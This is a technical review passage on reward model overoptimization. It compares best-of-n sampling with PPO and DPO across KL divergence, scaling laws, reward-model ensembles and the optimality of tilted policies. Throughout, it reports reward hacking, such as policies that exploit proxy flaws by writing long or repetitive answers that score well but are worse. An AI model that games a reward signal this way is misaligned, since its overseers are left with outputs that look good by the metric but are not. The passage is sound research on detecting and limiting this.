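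The two curves are hard to tell apart over this range of M. As M goes from 600 to 300,000, log M only doubles, from 6.4 to 12.6, and a square root is almost a straight line over that range. If the curves agree at both ends, they never differ by more than about 4% of the total rise. The data therefore support slow, roughly logarithmic growth more strongly than they support the square root that the theorem predicts.

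The number of comparisons per prompt was fixed at 300, so the versions with more data had also seen more prompts, and the smallest version had learned from just two. It had also received a single training update, compared with 500 for the largest. Some of the improvement may therefore come from longer training, although the earlier finding that repeated passes over the same data don't help makes this less likely. For the four prompts that the team examined, the gold rewards weren't Gaussian but skewed towards low values, so the best answers stood out less than the theory assumes.

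### What this means for choosing n

If the law R = d(α − βd) holds, the best n is about exp(1 + (α/2β)²). Because of the exponential, a small error in β changes the best n a lot. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, the best n is about 1,400. If β is really 0.18, it is about 6,100, and if β is really 0.22, it is about 475.

The gold reward is much less sensitive. If d misses its best value by a given fraction, the gain falls short of its maximum by the square of that fraction. When β is 0.2, the gain is only about 1% below its maximum at both n = 475 and n = 6,100. Even at half the best d, best-of-n achieves three-quarters of the maximum gain, and in this example that takes 12 answers, compared with 1,400 for the maximum. This fits OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* (2022), which reports that even best-of-4 significantly increased how often people preferred WebGPT's answers.

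Choosing too small an n therefore loses little reward and saves a lot of computation. An n that is far too large wastes computation and may give worse results than no selection. A developer can measure the gold reward, or human preferences, at a few moderate values of n and stop when doubling n brings no clear improvement. A single measurement at a large n is less informative because the same gold reward occurs on both sides of the peak.

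The theorem of Aouad and colleagues suggests how n should change when the reward model gets more data. They recommend a KL divergence close to log(pM), where M is the number of comparisons. Ten times as many comparisons would then allow 2.3 more nats, or about ten times as many answers. But the gain they prove achievable depends on √M, which suggests that n should only about triple for the same increase in data. Since p is unknown, neither rule gives a starting value for n.

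*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf et al., 2025) proves that, under certain conditions, the true reward can only keep rising, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or keep falling as optimization increases. It therefore need not have a peak. The parabola of Gao and colleagues can also take all four shapes if α and β may be negative. Because the curve changes direction at most once, a simple search on prompts with known true rewards can find the best n.

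For problems with checkable answers, *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) traces the difference between steady improvement and reward hacking to which answers get the highest scores. If correct answers dominate the highest scores, best-of-n can keep improving as n grows, even when the overall score distribution has heavy tails. On datasets with reward hacking, a method based on this analysis outperformed ordinary best-of-n with much less computation.

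Another option is to keep n large but select less strictly, as soft best-of-n does. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) finds that, in models that control robots, a larger n increasingly favors actions whose predicted scores are too high. With n fixed at 75, the researchers tested soft best-of-n at four degrees of softness on 60 cases, with ten repetitions each. It helped only modestly, and no single setting was best for both completing tasks safely and avoiding violations under every type of scoring error.

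## Best-of-n and reinforcement learning at the same KL divergence

Experiments going back to 2020 suggest that the same KL divergence doesn't represent the same amount of optimization in best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning. A developer therefore probably can't use a best-of-n curve to decide when to stop reinforcement learning on the same reward model. If the gold reward of best-of-n peaks at 6 nats, for example, the gold reward of PPO may peak at a different KL divergence.

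### 18 nats of PPO

Stiennon and colleagues used both methods in their summarization project. The best-of-n policies they list were 1.2 to 5.2 nats from the supervised model, and the PPO policies were 1.8 to 19 nats from it. The last column of the table gives the n at which the analytic formula yields the same divergence.

| PPO policy | KL penalty β | KL divergence in nats | n with the same divergence |
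| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.3 billion parameters, first reward model | 0.35 | 1.8 | 15 |
| 1.3 billion, third reward model | 0.10 | 3.8 | 120 |
| 1.3 billion, third reward model | 0.07 | 9.4 | 33,000 |
| 1.3 billion, third reward model | 0.05 | 19.0 | 490 million |
| 1.3 billion, final reward model | 0.05 | 18.0 | 180 million |
| 6.7 billion, final reward model | 0.05 | 14.0 | 3.3 million |

Labelers judged best-of-n and PPO policies with the same average reward to be similar in quality, even though the PPO policies had moved further from the supervised model. The team reports this in an appendix without showing the data.

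If KL divergence measured how hard a policy had optimized its reward, the final 1.3-billion-parameter policy would be comparable to picking the best of 180 million summaries. The team tested best-of-n only up to n = 2,048, so any best-of-n policy that matched a PPO policy's reward did so at a KL divergence of at most 6.6 nats. The misspelled summaries about the "28yo dude" came from a PPO policy at about 250 nats, which by the same measure would correspond to an n of about 10¹⁰⁹.

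Part of the difference may come from the sampling temperature. The best-of-n distances are measured from the supervised model at temperature 0.7, whereas the KL term in PPO is measured from the model's unmodified probabilities. The best-of-n distances therefore leave out the divergence caused by lowering the temperature. If a model chooses between two tokens with probabilities of 80% and 20%, a temperature of 0.7 changes them to 88% and 12%, which is a divergence of 0.022 nats. Over 48 such tokens, that adds up to about one nat, and choices among many plausible tokens can add more. The published numbers are not enough to determine how much of the gap this explains.

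### The law for PPO

Gao and colleagues also ran PPO against their proxies, with mostly default settings and, in the main experiments, no KL penalty. The gold reward followed

R(d) = d · (α − β log d),

where d is again the square root of the KL divergence, and α and β take different values than for best-of-n. The peak follows in three steps:

1. By the product rule, the slope of the curve is α − β log d − β.
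2. The slope is zero when log d = α/β − 1, so the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1).
3. At that point the expression in brackets equals β, so the gold reward is β · e^(α/β − 1).

| | Best-of-n | PPO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gold reward | d(α − βd) | d(α − β log d) |
| Distance d at the peak | α/2β | e^(α/β − 1) |
| Gold reward at the peak | α²/4β | β · e^(α/β − 1) |
| Distance d at which the gain is gone | α/β | e^(α/β) |
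| KL divergence there, relative to the peak | 4 times | 7.4 times |

Since log d grows much more slowly than d, the PPO curve bends down more gently. The next table compares the two laws using invented values, with β = 0.2 for both, α = 1 for best-of-n and α = 0.6 for PPO.

| KL divergence in nats | Gold reward, best-of-n | Gold reward, PPO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 3.2 | 1.15 | 0.86 |
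| 6.25 | 1.25 | 1.04 |
| 10 | 1.16 | 1.17 |
| 25 | out of reach | 1.39 |
| 55 | out of reach | 1.48 |
| 100 | out of reach | 1.40 |

In this example, gold reward peaks at 6.25 nats for best-of-n and at 55 nats for PPO. A developer who stopped PPO at 6.25 nats because best-of-n peaks there would get only about 70% of the gold reward PPO could reach.

Where the PPO peak falls depends very strongly on β, because β appears in an exponent. Raising β from 0.2 to 0.3 moves the peak from 55 nats to 7.4 and lowers the gold reward there from 1.48 to 0.82. Gao and colleagues found that a single value of α fitted proxies of all sizes, so a larger proxy helped only by lowering β.

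The PPO law can't be right for very small d, where its slope becomes infinite. The team acknowledges this and tried replacing log d with log(1 + d), which gives a finite slope at the origin, but it predicted results at larger divergences much less accurately. They also tried a power law, d(α − βd^γ), which needs a third adjustable number, and its best fits had a small γ. This is nearly the same curve as the PPO law, because (d^γ − 1)/γ approaches log d as γ approaches 0. With γ = 1, the power law is the best-of-n law. The PPO and best-of-n laws therefore belong to one family and differ in how quickly the harm from optimization grows with distance.

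The flaw near the origin probably matters little in practice. In the example above, the PPO law exceeds the limit of √2 · d for Gaussian-like gold rewards only at KL divergences below about 0.0003 nats.

### The same policies plotted against proxy reward

Gao and colleagues concluded that PPO uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the gold reward and to overoptimize. The two methods' curves look much more alike when the horizontal axis shows the proxy reward rather than KL divergence, as one would expect from what the labelers said in the summarization project.

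Best-of-n and PPO still aren't identical. PPO starts with a larger gap between proxy and gold reward, so it needs a higher proxy reward than best-of-n to reach the same gold reward. Later it overtakes best-of-n and peaks at a higher gold reward. The results were visually similar in WebGPT's web-browsing setting.

In other experiments, cited in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025), best-of-n often achieved a better trade-off between win rate and KL divergence than reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

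### Where the extra nats go

One explanation from Gao and colleagues is that a policy can change in ways that don't affect the reward. Suppose a summary has 20 places where the model chooses between two equally good synonyms, each with probability one half. If training shifts each choice to 75/25, each shift adds 0.131 nats of KL divergence, for a total of 2.6 nats, but neither the proxy nor the gold reward changes.

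Best-of-n can't waste KL divergence in this way. It multiplies an answer's probability by a factor that depends only on the quantile of the answer's score, so the relative probability of two wordings with nearly the same score stays nearly the same. PPO has no such restriction. When an answer scores well, the update makes all of its tokens more likely, including the ones that had no influence on the score. Updates for one prompt also change the weights the model uses for every other prompt.

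A targeted change can also alter behavior substantially while adding very little KL divergence. For example, the hypothetical policy that gives one nearly impossible answer 1% of the time is only 0.40 nats from the reference policy.

Gao and colleagues also point to how the divergence builds up. In best-of-n it grows only with log n, whereas each PPO update starts from the result of the previous one. Without a KL penalty, PPO's divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of updates. At that rate, if 100 updates take the policy 1 nat from its starting point, 1,000 updates take it 100 nats away. One would expect this if successive updates push in roughly the same direction, so that d, the square root of the KL divergence, grows steadily. If the updates were in unrelated directions, the KL divergence would grow in proportion to their number.

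This explains how PPO reaches KL divergences that best-of-n never could, but not why PPO gets less reward per nat, because a plot of reward against KL divergence doesn't depend on how many updates PPO took. Wasted changes better explain the low efficiency.

The inefficiency also can't come from the objective of KL-penalized reinforcement learning, since its optimum, the tilted policy, earns at least as much proxy reward as any other policy at the same KL divergence. It must come from how PPO approaches that optimum, or from running PPO without the penalty. Aouad and colleagues give some indirect support for this. The peak gold reward of their tilted policy grew with the amount of preference data much as that of best-of-n did. However, they only approximated the tilted policy by reweighting 8,192 sampled answers per prompt, which can't produce a divergence above log 8,192, or about 9 nats.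 They therefore couldn't test the range in which PPO behaves so differently, and they list policy training as future work.

### A penalty that acted like early stopping

Gao and colleagues tested whether penalizing KL divergence makes PPO use it more efficiently. They trained policies with several KL penalties, using a policy and a proxy of 1.2 billion parameters each. The penalty increased the proxy reward at a given KL divergence but didn't measurably improve the gold reward. All the runs followed the same curve of gold reward against KL divergence, and a stronger penalty only made them stop earlier on it. Training without a penalty and stopping at the right moment would have given the same gold reward.

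With the penalty, then, the extra proxy reward brought no extra gold reward, so the gap between the two was larger. The researchers therefore set the penalty to zero in all their other experiments. They warn that the result could be particularly sensitive to the training settings, and say they have seen some evidence of this.

PPO's limit on the size of each update also slows the growth of the KL divergence from the reference policy. This limit seemed to cause less overoptimization than the explicit KL penalty, and the researchers say they don't know why.

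### Is proxy reward a better scale?

Gao and colleagues conclude that KL divergence gives clean trends for any one method, but that researchers shouldn't use it to compare how much different methods have optimized. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, reaches a similar conclusion for training, selection and changes to a model's prompt. A method may move far from its starting point to where the scorer is still accurate, or hardly move and put its probability on nearby outputs that the scorer misjudges. Wahi's argument is theoretical, with a small numerical example but no new language-model experiments.

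The obvious replacement for KL divergence is the proxy reward, since both methods are meant to raise it. It works better in the two experiments that compared them, but it also has problems.

The proxy reward has no natural zero or unit, so Gao and colleagues had to shift each proxy so that the reference policy averaged zero, and rescale it to fit a set of validation labels, before they could plot different proxies together. An experimenter also can't set the proxy reward in advance the way they can set n.

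A more serious problem is that two policies can have the same average proxy reward for different reasons. Suppose a proxy is accurate for most answers but gives a score of 2 to one kind of faulty answer whose gold reward is −1. One policy always gives honest answers with a score of 1, so its average gold reward is 1. Another gives mediocre answers with a score of 0 half the time and these faulty answers the other half. Its average proxy reward is also 1, but its average gold reward is −0.5. The larger initial gap under PPO is a mild case of this problem.

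Best-of-n depends only on how a reward model ranks answers, while reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart the scores are. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks every answer correctly is always optimal for best-of-n, but in reinforcement learning it can lead to worse results than a less accurate one. A reward model that does better than another in a best-of-n test can therefore be better for selecting answers but worse for training.

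The proxy reward is a better scale than KL divergence for comparing methods on one reward model. For comparing reward models under best-of-n, n is enough. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) uses n this way, relying on it only to put the same optimization pressure on every reward model, and treats the analytic formula as an upper limit on the divergence. The study also applies RLOO, a newer reinforcement-learning algorithm that compares each answer's reward with the average for the other answers to the same prompt.

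### Errors in both distances

The analytic formula can overstate the KL divergence of best-of-n but never understate it, so correcting it widens the gap between the methods. In the invented example, both methods have a gold reward of about 1.16 at 10 nats, which is the formula's value for n = 60,000. If repeated answers lower the true divergence at that n to 8 nats, best-of-n gets 1.16 at a divergence where PPO gets 1.11.

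For small n and varied answers, the correction is slight. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (2026) computed the divergence of best-of-2 in several settings and found medians between 0.166 and 0.193 nats, compared with 0.193 from the formula. In four cases the divergence was at most 0.10 nats. All four came from a set of expert-rated summaries in which 85–89% of items shared the top proxy score, and these ties limited how far selection could shift the distribution.

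The distances for PPO can also be wrong. The straightforward estimate averages log(q/p) over answers from the trained policy, but it is noisy and can be negative. Coste and colleagues instead averaged half the square of log(q/p). This is close to the true divergence for small changes. In the toy model with probabilities of 75% and 25%, it gives 0.122 nats instead of 0.131. For large changes it can be far too high. If training makes the model always give an answer that used to have a probability of 1%, the true divergence is 4.6 nats and the estimate is 10.6. Applying the formula to each token and adding the results would usually reduce the error, since most tokens change less than whole answers do.

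Coste and colleagues warn that their PPO and best-of-n plots have different KL scales, partly for this reason. Overestimating PPO's KL divergence makes PPO look less efficient than it is, so correcting the estimate would narrow the gap between the two methods, while correcting the best-of-n formula would widen it. Correcting the PPO estimate is unlikely to close the gap, because Stiennon and colleagues and Gao and colleagues also found one, but the gap's exact size depends on how each team measured PPO's KL divergence.

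### Reward models that pass one test and fail the other

Coste and colleagues give the clearest example of why the difference matters in practice. They asked whether several reward models together are harder to overoptimize than one. They trained five proxies on the same data, with different random starting values and a different order of examples, and combined their scores in three ways: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a constant times the variance, which penalizes disagreement.

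Suppose that five proxies score two answers. The first answer gets 1.0, 1.1, 0.9 and 1.0 from four of them and 3.0 from the fifth, which is faulty. The second answer gets 1.2 from all five. Ranking by the average puts the first answer ahead, 1.4 to 1.2, because of the faulty proxy's score. Ranking by the lowest score puts the second answer ahead, 1.2 to 0.9, and so does ranking by the average minus half the variance, 1.2 to 1.08.

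The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, and most proxies had 44 million. The gold model was a reward model with 7 billion parameters, trained on human preferences. To imitate disagreement among human labelers, the team also ran versions in which 25% of the preference labels were wrong.

With best-of-n up to n = 12,500, or 8.4 nats, the two cautious combinations showed no overoptimization, with either clean or noisy labels. The plain average overoptimized when labels were noisy. Compared with single proxies, the ensembles improved the final gold reward by about 30% with clean labels and by up to about 75% with noisy labels.

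Under PPO, the same two combinations reduced overoptimization but didn't eliminate it. Eliminating it also required a small KL penalty of 0.01, which didn't noticeably reduce performance. With a single proxy trained on noisy labels, avoiding overoptimization required a penalty of 0.2, which significantly reduced performance. With the small penalty, the ensembles remained stable even when PPO ran for 10,000 steps instead of 3,000.

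The cautious ensembles would have seemed safe to optimize if the team had tested them only with best-of-n. PPO optimized the same scores much further, with most runs ending below 150 nats on the team's scale, and exposed faults that 12,500 samples had not revealed. The team also reproduced the main trends of Gao and colleagues for both methods, but it had difficulty observing overoptimization with best-of-n within its sampling budget, so it added wrong labels to make the effect visible.

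The answers also failed in different ways. When asked for the closest airport to Seattle, both methods named the right one. Best-of-12,500 with a single proxy then added a garbled remark about a direct flight from San Francisco, while the PPO policy kept repeating that the airport was a major hub for a variety of airlines. The researchers think that the proxy had learned to reward length regardless of content. Best-of-n can exploit this fault only to the extent that the reference policy already writes such answers. If the reference policy produced the repetitive text once in a billion answers, best-of-12,500 would return it at most once in 80,000 runs, while PPO could learn to write it every time.

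### Overoptimization without a reward model

Some widely used training methods don't have a separate proxy reward that one could plot. The best known is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preference comparisons directly. It starts from the formula for the tilted policy and solves it for the reward, which gives

r(y) = β · log( q(y) / p(y) ) + a constant.

A model's probabilities therefore define a reward. DPO puts this expression for the reward into the Bradley–Terry loss, where the constant cancels, and adjusts the model until the implied rewards fit the comparisons.

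In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested DPO and two variants, IPO and SLiC, on the Reddit summarization task. They used models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and seven values of β, and GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with human-written ones. For all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. When β was low enough to let the model move far from its starting point, the model often did best after only a quarter of the training data and then got worse. The smallest model overoptimized almost immediately, while the largest was more robust and showed little or no decline with IPO.

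The PPO law fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. But a quadratic curve in d, the form of the best-of-n law, fitted about as well. The finding that overoptimization is common across methods is therefore better supported than the exact difference between log d and d. The main evidence for that difference is still the experiment by Gao and colleagues.

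Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to how little the comparisons constrain the model. For example, a model might have three possible answers and two contradictory labels, one preferring the first answer to the second and the other the reverse. The loss is lowest whenever the first two answers are equally likely relative to the reference policy. A model that gives each of them half the time satisfies this, and so does one that has moved all its probability to the third answer, which no labeler has seen. Best-of-n can't drift like this, because an answer that nobody rated must still be sampled from the reference policy and get the highest score.

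### Distance from the reward model's training data

PPO and DPO both end up with answers about which the preference data say little. One remedy is to collect new comparisons during training and retrain the reward model on them. Gao and colleagues used their PPO law to estimate how much this helps. Suppose training covers a total distance d in k equal stages, with a fresh reward model for each, and that α and β stay the same. Each stage then earns (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), and the total is

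R = d · (α − β log d + β log k).

The gain over a single stage is β · d · log k. In the example with β = 0.2, splitting the 55 nats at the peak into two stages would raise the gold reward from 1.48 to 2.50. The calculation assumes that the distances d add across stages. It must fail for large k because the law doesn't hold for very short stages. The researchers didn't test it.

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, update the reward model without new labels. They retrain it on the old comparisons, giving more weight to those whose answers have become more likely under the current policy. Each comparison's weight is the product of the factors by which training has changed the probabilities of its two answers. On summarization and chatbot tasks, this method produced better policies than standard PPO and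 DPO.

Their error bound grows in proportion to the largest weight, which the KL divergence doesn't limit. For best-of-n, each factor is at most n, so no comparison can have a weight above n², or 4,096 for best-of-64. A PPO policy at the same KL divergence has no such limit, and a reward model that is reliable enough for best-of-n may not be reliable enough for the PPO policy.

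## How close best-of-n comes to the best policy for its KL divergence

PPO needs far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain in reward. The tilted policy, which is the optimum of the KL-penalized reinforcement learning objective, has the highest expected reward of any policy with the same KL divergence, so the objective doesn't cause PPO's inefficiency. A short proof of this also lets us calculate how far best-of-n is from the optimum.

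### Why no policy beats the tilted policy

The tilted policy q* multiplies each answer's reference probability p by exp(r/β)/Z. Take any other policy q and average log(q/q*) over q's own answers. This gives

KL(q ‖ q*) = KL(q ‖ p) − E_q[r]/β + log Z.

If q is q* itself, the left side is zero, which fixes log Z. Substituting that value back and rearranging gives

E_q*[r] − E_q[r] = β · [ KL(q ‖ q*) + KL(q* ‖ p) − KL(q ‖ p) ].

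Suppose q has the same KL divergence from the reference policy as q*. The last two terms then cancel, and q's expected reward is lower than q*'s by β·KL(q ‖ q*), which is zero only if the two policies are identical. If q has a smaller KL divergence from the reference policy, the gap is larger than β·KL(q ‖ q*). The tilted policy q* therefore has a higher expected reward than any other policy whose KL divergence from the reference policy is no larger than its own.

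*Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian and colleagues, 2024) proves the same uniqueness result. It also shows that any policy that stays within the KL budget and comes within ε of the optimal reward is within ε/β nats of the tilted policy. With β = 0.1, a policy that earns 0.01 less than the optimum is at most 0.1 nats away.

All of this concerns the score being optimized. The best policy for a faulty score may be a poor one for the gold reward.

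### The reward for which best-of-n is optimal

Sessa and colleagues pointed out that, when there are no ties, best-of-n is the tilted policy for the reward log u with β = 1/(n−1), where u is the answer's quantile. Best-of-64 has an average log quantile of −1/64, compared with −1 for the reference policy, and no other policy within 3.17 nats of the reference policy does as well.

Best-of-n is the tilted policy for the reward log u at every n, and only the weight on that reward changes. This is informative because the reward stays the same. Any policy q is a tilted policy if the reward can be chosen freely, since log(q/p) with β = 1 gives q. When answers can repeat, the reward depends slightly on n. The exact formula of Sessa and colleagues then adds a correction to log u that lies between 0 and log n/(n−1), and this upper limit is 0.46 for n = 4 and 0.07 for n = 64. They found that the correction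 didn't matter much in training.

Most people who optimize a reward model care about the reward itself, not the log of its quantile. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, by Balasundaram and Rameshwar, gives the exact condition under which best-of-n is also the tilted policy for the raw reward, when answers don't tie. The rewards of the reference policy's answers must satisfy

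P(r ≤ x) = exp((x − b)/s) for x up to b,

where b is the highest possible reward and s is a positive scale. In other words, the distance of a random answer below the ceiling b must follow an exponential distribution with mean s. If s is 1, a tenth of the answers are more than 2.3 points below the ceiling and a hundredth are more than 4.6 below. The reward is then b + s·log u, and best-of-n is the tilted policy with β = s/(n−1) for every n.

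Best-of-n never matches the tilted policy exactly when the list of answers is finite, but it can come extremely close. For d equally likely answers with rewards of this form, the paper shows that the KL divergence from best-of-n to the tilted policy is about n/(8(n−2)d²) when n is at least 4. With 100 answers and n = 10, the divergence is about 0.000016 nats.

Gaussian rewards have no ceiling, so best-of-n isn't optimal for them. The tilted policy shifts the whole bell curve upwards, raising the mean reward by exactly σ√(2K) for K nats of KL divergence. At the KL divergence of best-of-4, it gains 1.13 standard deviations, while best-of-4 gains 1.03. To match best-of-64, the tilted policy would need about 2.75 nats instead of 3.17. These differences are too small to explain on their own why PPO looked worse. Real rewards may be closer to the case that favors best-of-n, since the gold rewards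 that Aouad and colleagues examined were skewed towards low values, as the exponential condition requires.

*Sample, Don't Search* (2025) derives an approximate conversion between the two policies under strong assumptions. It treats best-of-n as a tilt of the raw reward, with β falling roughly as σ/√(2 log n). Raising n from 64 to 4,096 would then lower β only by a factor of 1.4.

Best-of-n also gains less reward than it could when rewards vary more on some prompts than on others. Without ties, it has the same KL divergence on every prompt, whereas a tilted policy with one β for all prompts has a larger KL divergence where rewards vary more. Suppose rewards are Gaussian, with a standard deviation of 1 on half the prompts and 3 on the other half. The tilted policy's KL divergence is then nine times as large on the prompts with the larger standard deviation. Any policy with the same KL divergence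 on every prompt gains at least 11% less reward than the tilted policy for the same average KL divergence.

Soft best-of-n can approximate the tilted policy for the raw reward without training. It approaches that policy as n grows with the softness fixed. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* gives bounds on the remaining distance for finite n.

### Win rate as the goal

In *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024) argue that when all the evidence comes from preferences, the goal should be the win rate against the reference policy rather than the average reward. Stretching the reward scale changes the average but not which of two answers is better. This argument is weaker if the Bradley–Terry model holds, because differences in reward then determine how often people prefer one answer to another. Gui and colleagues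 also accept that the win rate is unsuitable when a large win should count for more than a small one.

Without ties, a policy's win rate is the average quantile of its answers. The best policy for this goal is therefore the tilted policy with u itself as the reward, which multiplies the probability of an answer at quantile u by

c·e^(cu) / (e^c − 1),

where c sets the strength. Integrating gives its win rate W and its KL divergence:

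W = 1/(1 − e^(−c)) − 1/c,

KL = c·W − log( (e^c − 1)/c ).

Best-of-4 wins 80% of the time and has a KL divergence of 0.636 nats. For the tilted policy to win 80% of the time, c must be about 4.80. Its KL divergence is then 3.840 − 3.223 = 0.617 nats, so best-of-4 has 3% more KL divergence than necessary for that win rate. With a KL divergence of 0.636 nats, the tilted policy would win 80.4% of the time.

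The two policies reach 80% differently. The tilted policy makes the top answer 4.8 times as likely and leaves the worst answers with 4% of their original probability. Best-of-4 makes the top answer only four times as likely and practically eliminates the worst answers. Best-of-4 never makes any answer more than four times as likely, and the tilted policy exceeds that limit even though it has the lowest KL divergence. A developer who worries about rare harmful answers could reasonably accept best-of-4's extra 0.02 nats of KL divergence.

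Beirami and colleagues compare best-of-n with rewind-and-repeat, which draws answers until one scores above a threshold. If a draw passes with probability w, rewind-and-repeat has a win rate of 1 − w/2. The table shows what each method needs to reach the same win rate.

| Win rate | n | Best-of-n, nats | Optimal tilt, nats | Threshold, nats | Average draws with threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
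| 66.7% | 2 | 0.193 | 0.173 | 0.405 | 1.5 |
| 80.0% | 4 | 0.636 | 0.617 | 0.916 | 2.5 |
| 88.9% | 8 | 1.204 | 1.197 | 1.504 | 4.5 |
| 98.5% | 64 | 3.175 | 3.174 | 3.481 | 32.5 |

Best-of-n is furthest from the optimum at n = 2, where it wins 66.7% of the time and the optimal tilt would win 67.6% with the same KL divergence. Gui and colleagues report that the difference is always below one percentage point. By n = 64 it is negligible. The threshold method's KL divergence is about 0.3 nats higher than that of best-of-n, but it needs only about half as many draws. Beirami and colleagues therefore recommend best-of-n for preserving the model's other abilities, and the threshold method for raising the reward when compute is limited.

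These results hold however a model generates text, as long as ties are negligible. The trade-off between win rate and KL divergence is the same for every prompt, so allowing the same KL divergence for each is optimal here.

Beirami and colleagues use a model whose three answers have probabilities 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 to show what happens when ties matter. Counting a tie as half a win, these answers beat a random draw with probability 0.15, 0.60 and 0.95. (The paper prints 0.3, 0.75 and 0.95, which fit probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.) The optimal tilt in the next table has the same win rate as best-of-4, and the threshold method rejects only the worst answer.

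| Policy | Worst | Middle | Best | Win rate | KL in nats |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reference | 0.300 | 0.600 | 0.100 | 50.0% | 0 |
| Best-of-3 | 0.027 | 0.702 | 0.271 | 68.3% | 0.315 |
| Best-of-4 | 0.008 | 0.648 | 0.344 | 71.7% | 0.445 |
| Optimal tilt | 0.045 | 0.564 | 0.391 | 71.7% | 0.413 |
| Threshold | 0 | 0.857 | 0.143 | 65.0% | 0.357 |

Best-of-4 and the optimal tilt give quite different probabilities, but their KL divergences are only 0.03 nats apart. Best-of-3 has a higher win rate and a lower KL divergence than the threshold method. Policies that behave differently can therefore achieve good trade-offs, and you can't tell which answers a policy gives from its position on a plot of win rate against KL divergence.

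Repeated answers lower the KL divergence of best-of-n, but they also lower its win rate. Beirami and colleagues conjecture that the second effect always wins, so that reaching a win rate of W takes best-of-n at least

log( W/(1−W) ) + 1/W − 2

nats, which is what it takes without ties. For 71.7% this comes to 0.32 nats, well below the 0.445 that best-of-4 needs in the example. They haven't proved the conjecture.

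### Long answers

A different line of work shows that best-of-n approaches the tilted policy for the raw reward as answers get longer. Yang and colleagues consider answers of m tokens. They assume that the model draws each token independently from the same distribution, and that an answer's reward is the sum of its tokens' rewards. They let n grow as exp(mδ), so that the KL budget is δ nats per token. The argument runs as follows:

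1. The chance that a random answer has an average reward per token of at least s falls roughly as exp(−m·J(s)). The rate J(s) is the smallest KL divergence per token that raises the average reward to s.
2. Among exp(mδ) draws, the best one should reach the level s at which J(s) = δ, since answers above that level are too rare.
3. The tilted policy with δ nats per token reaches the same level, because it earns the most reward for its KL divergence.
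4. Policies with nearly the same reward and KL budget must be close to each other, by the result about ε above.

The paper concludes that the KL divergence from best-of-n to the tilted policy, divided by m, goes to zero. The undivided divergence need not go to zero. Under these assumptions, the tilted policy draws its tokens independently, but best-of-n doesn't. In the paper's example with two tokens and n = 2, the token with the highest reward appears in each position 33.4% of the time under best-of-2. If the positions were independent, it would fill both 11.2% of the time, but it does so only 7.8% of the time.

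Balasundaram and Rameshwar extended the result to sequences in which each token may depend on a fixed number of preceding tokens. The reward is a sum of terms that each depend on two neighboring contexts. A penalty for repeating a word is one such reward. The sequence must be able to get from any context to any other, without being locked into a cycle. With n = exp(mδ), the KL divergence per token between best-of-n and the tilted policy again goes to zero.

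Real models are far from both settings. A language model writing a summary can look back at everything it has written so far, so the answer never becomes long compared with the model's memory. Reward models also judge whole answers, and whether a summary includes the woman's question to her boss can't be scored by adding up scores for neighboring words. The required n also becomes unrealistic for long answers. At 0.1 nats per token, it is about 120 for a 48-token summary but 5 × 10²¹ for a 500-token answer. Developers normally use the same n whatever the answer's length, and the theorems don't cover that case.

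*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* offers a bound for finite n, for rewards between −M and M and a tilted policy at log n nats. The KL divergence from best-of-n to that policy is at most

√(2π) · (M/β) · (e^(2M/β) − 1) / √n.

The exponential in the bound outweighs the √n in the denominator, so the bound doesn't shrink as n grows. The tilted policy can't change any probability by more than a factor of e^(2M/β), and to be log n nats away it must change some probability by at least a factor of n, so e^(2M/β) must be at least n. For n = 64, this makes the bound at least 41 nats, which is too large to be useful.

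Numerical tests are more encouraging. Yang and colleagues randomly generated reference probabilities and rewards for lists of answers. With more than 1,000 answers, best-of-n was always within 0.01 nats of the tilted policy for n up to 1,000. With fewer than ten answers, it was within 0.5 nats. These results may depend on how they generated the rewards, which were logs of random probabilities. If those probabilities come from normalizing uniform random numbers u, the rewards are log u plus a constant, which is exactly the case in which the two policies coincide.

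### Training a model to imitate best-of-n

If best-of-n is nearly optimal, a model that copies it should be economical too, and would need only one draw per query. The identity from the start of this section shows what imperfect copying costs. Call the best-of-n policy b and the trained policy q, and use log u as the reward. If q has the same average log quantile as b and answers don't tie, then

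KL(q ‖ p) = KL(b ‖ p) + KL(q ‖ b).

Every nat of imitation error, measured in this direction, is wasted. If the copy also uses certain synonyms more often, as in the earlier example with 20 word choices, it wastes 2.6 nats on a harmless change.

The obvious way to copy best-of-n is to fine-tune the model on the selected answers, which minimizes the KL divergence in the opposite direction, KL(b ‖ q). Gui and colleagues found that this fine-tuning brought only marginal improvement. Their own method, BoNBoN, also uses the lowest-scoring of the n answers. Exact best-of-8 multiplies each answer's probability by some factor, and the log of that factor is on average 18.15 higher for the best of eight draws than for the worst. BoNBoN trains the model towards this difference while also fine-tuning it on the best answers. Without the fine-tuning, the model could reach the target by making both answers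 less likely, and its responses tended to become very long.

In tests on dialogue and summarization with a 2.8-billion-parameter model and n = 8, BoNBoN achieved a much better win rate for its estimated KL divergence than DPO and IPO did. At similar win rates, the competing methods nearly doubled the average length of responses. In one dialogue comparison, BoNBoN's win rate was around 85%, compared with the 88.9% that exact best-of-8 would reach without ties. The researchers warn that their KL estimates corresponded poorly to visible changes such as length, so the exact values in nats are not very reliable.

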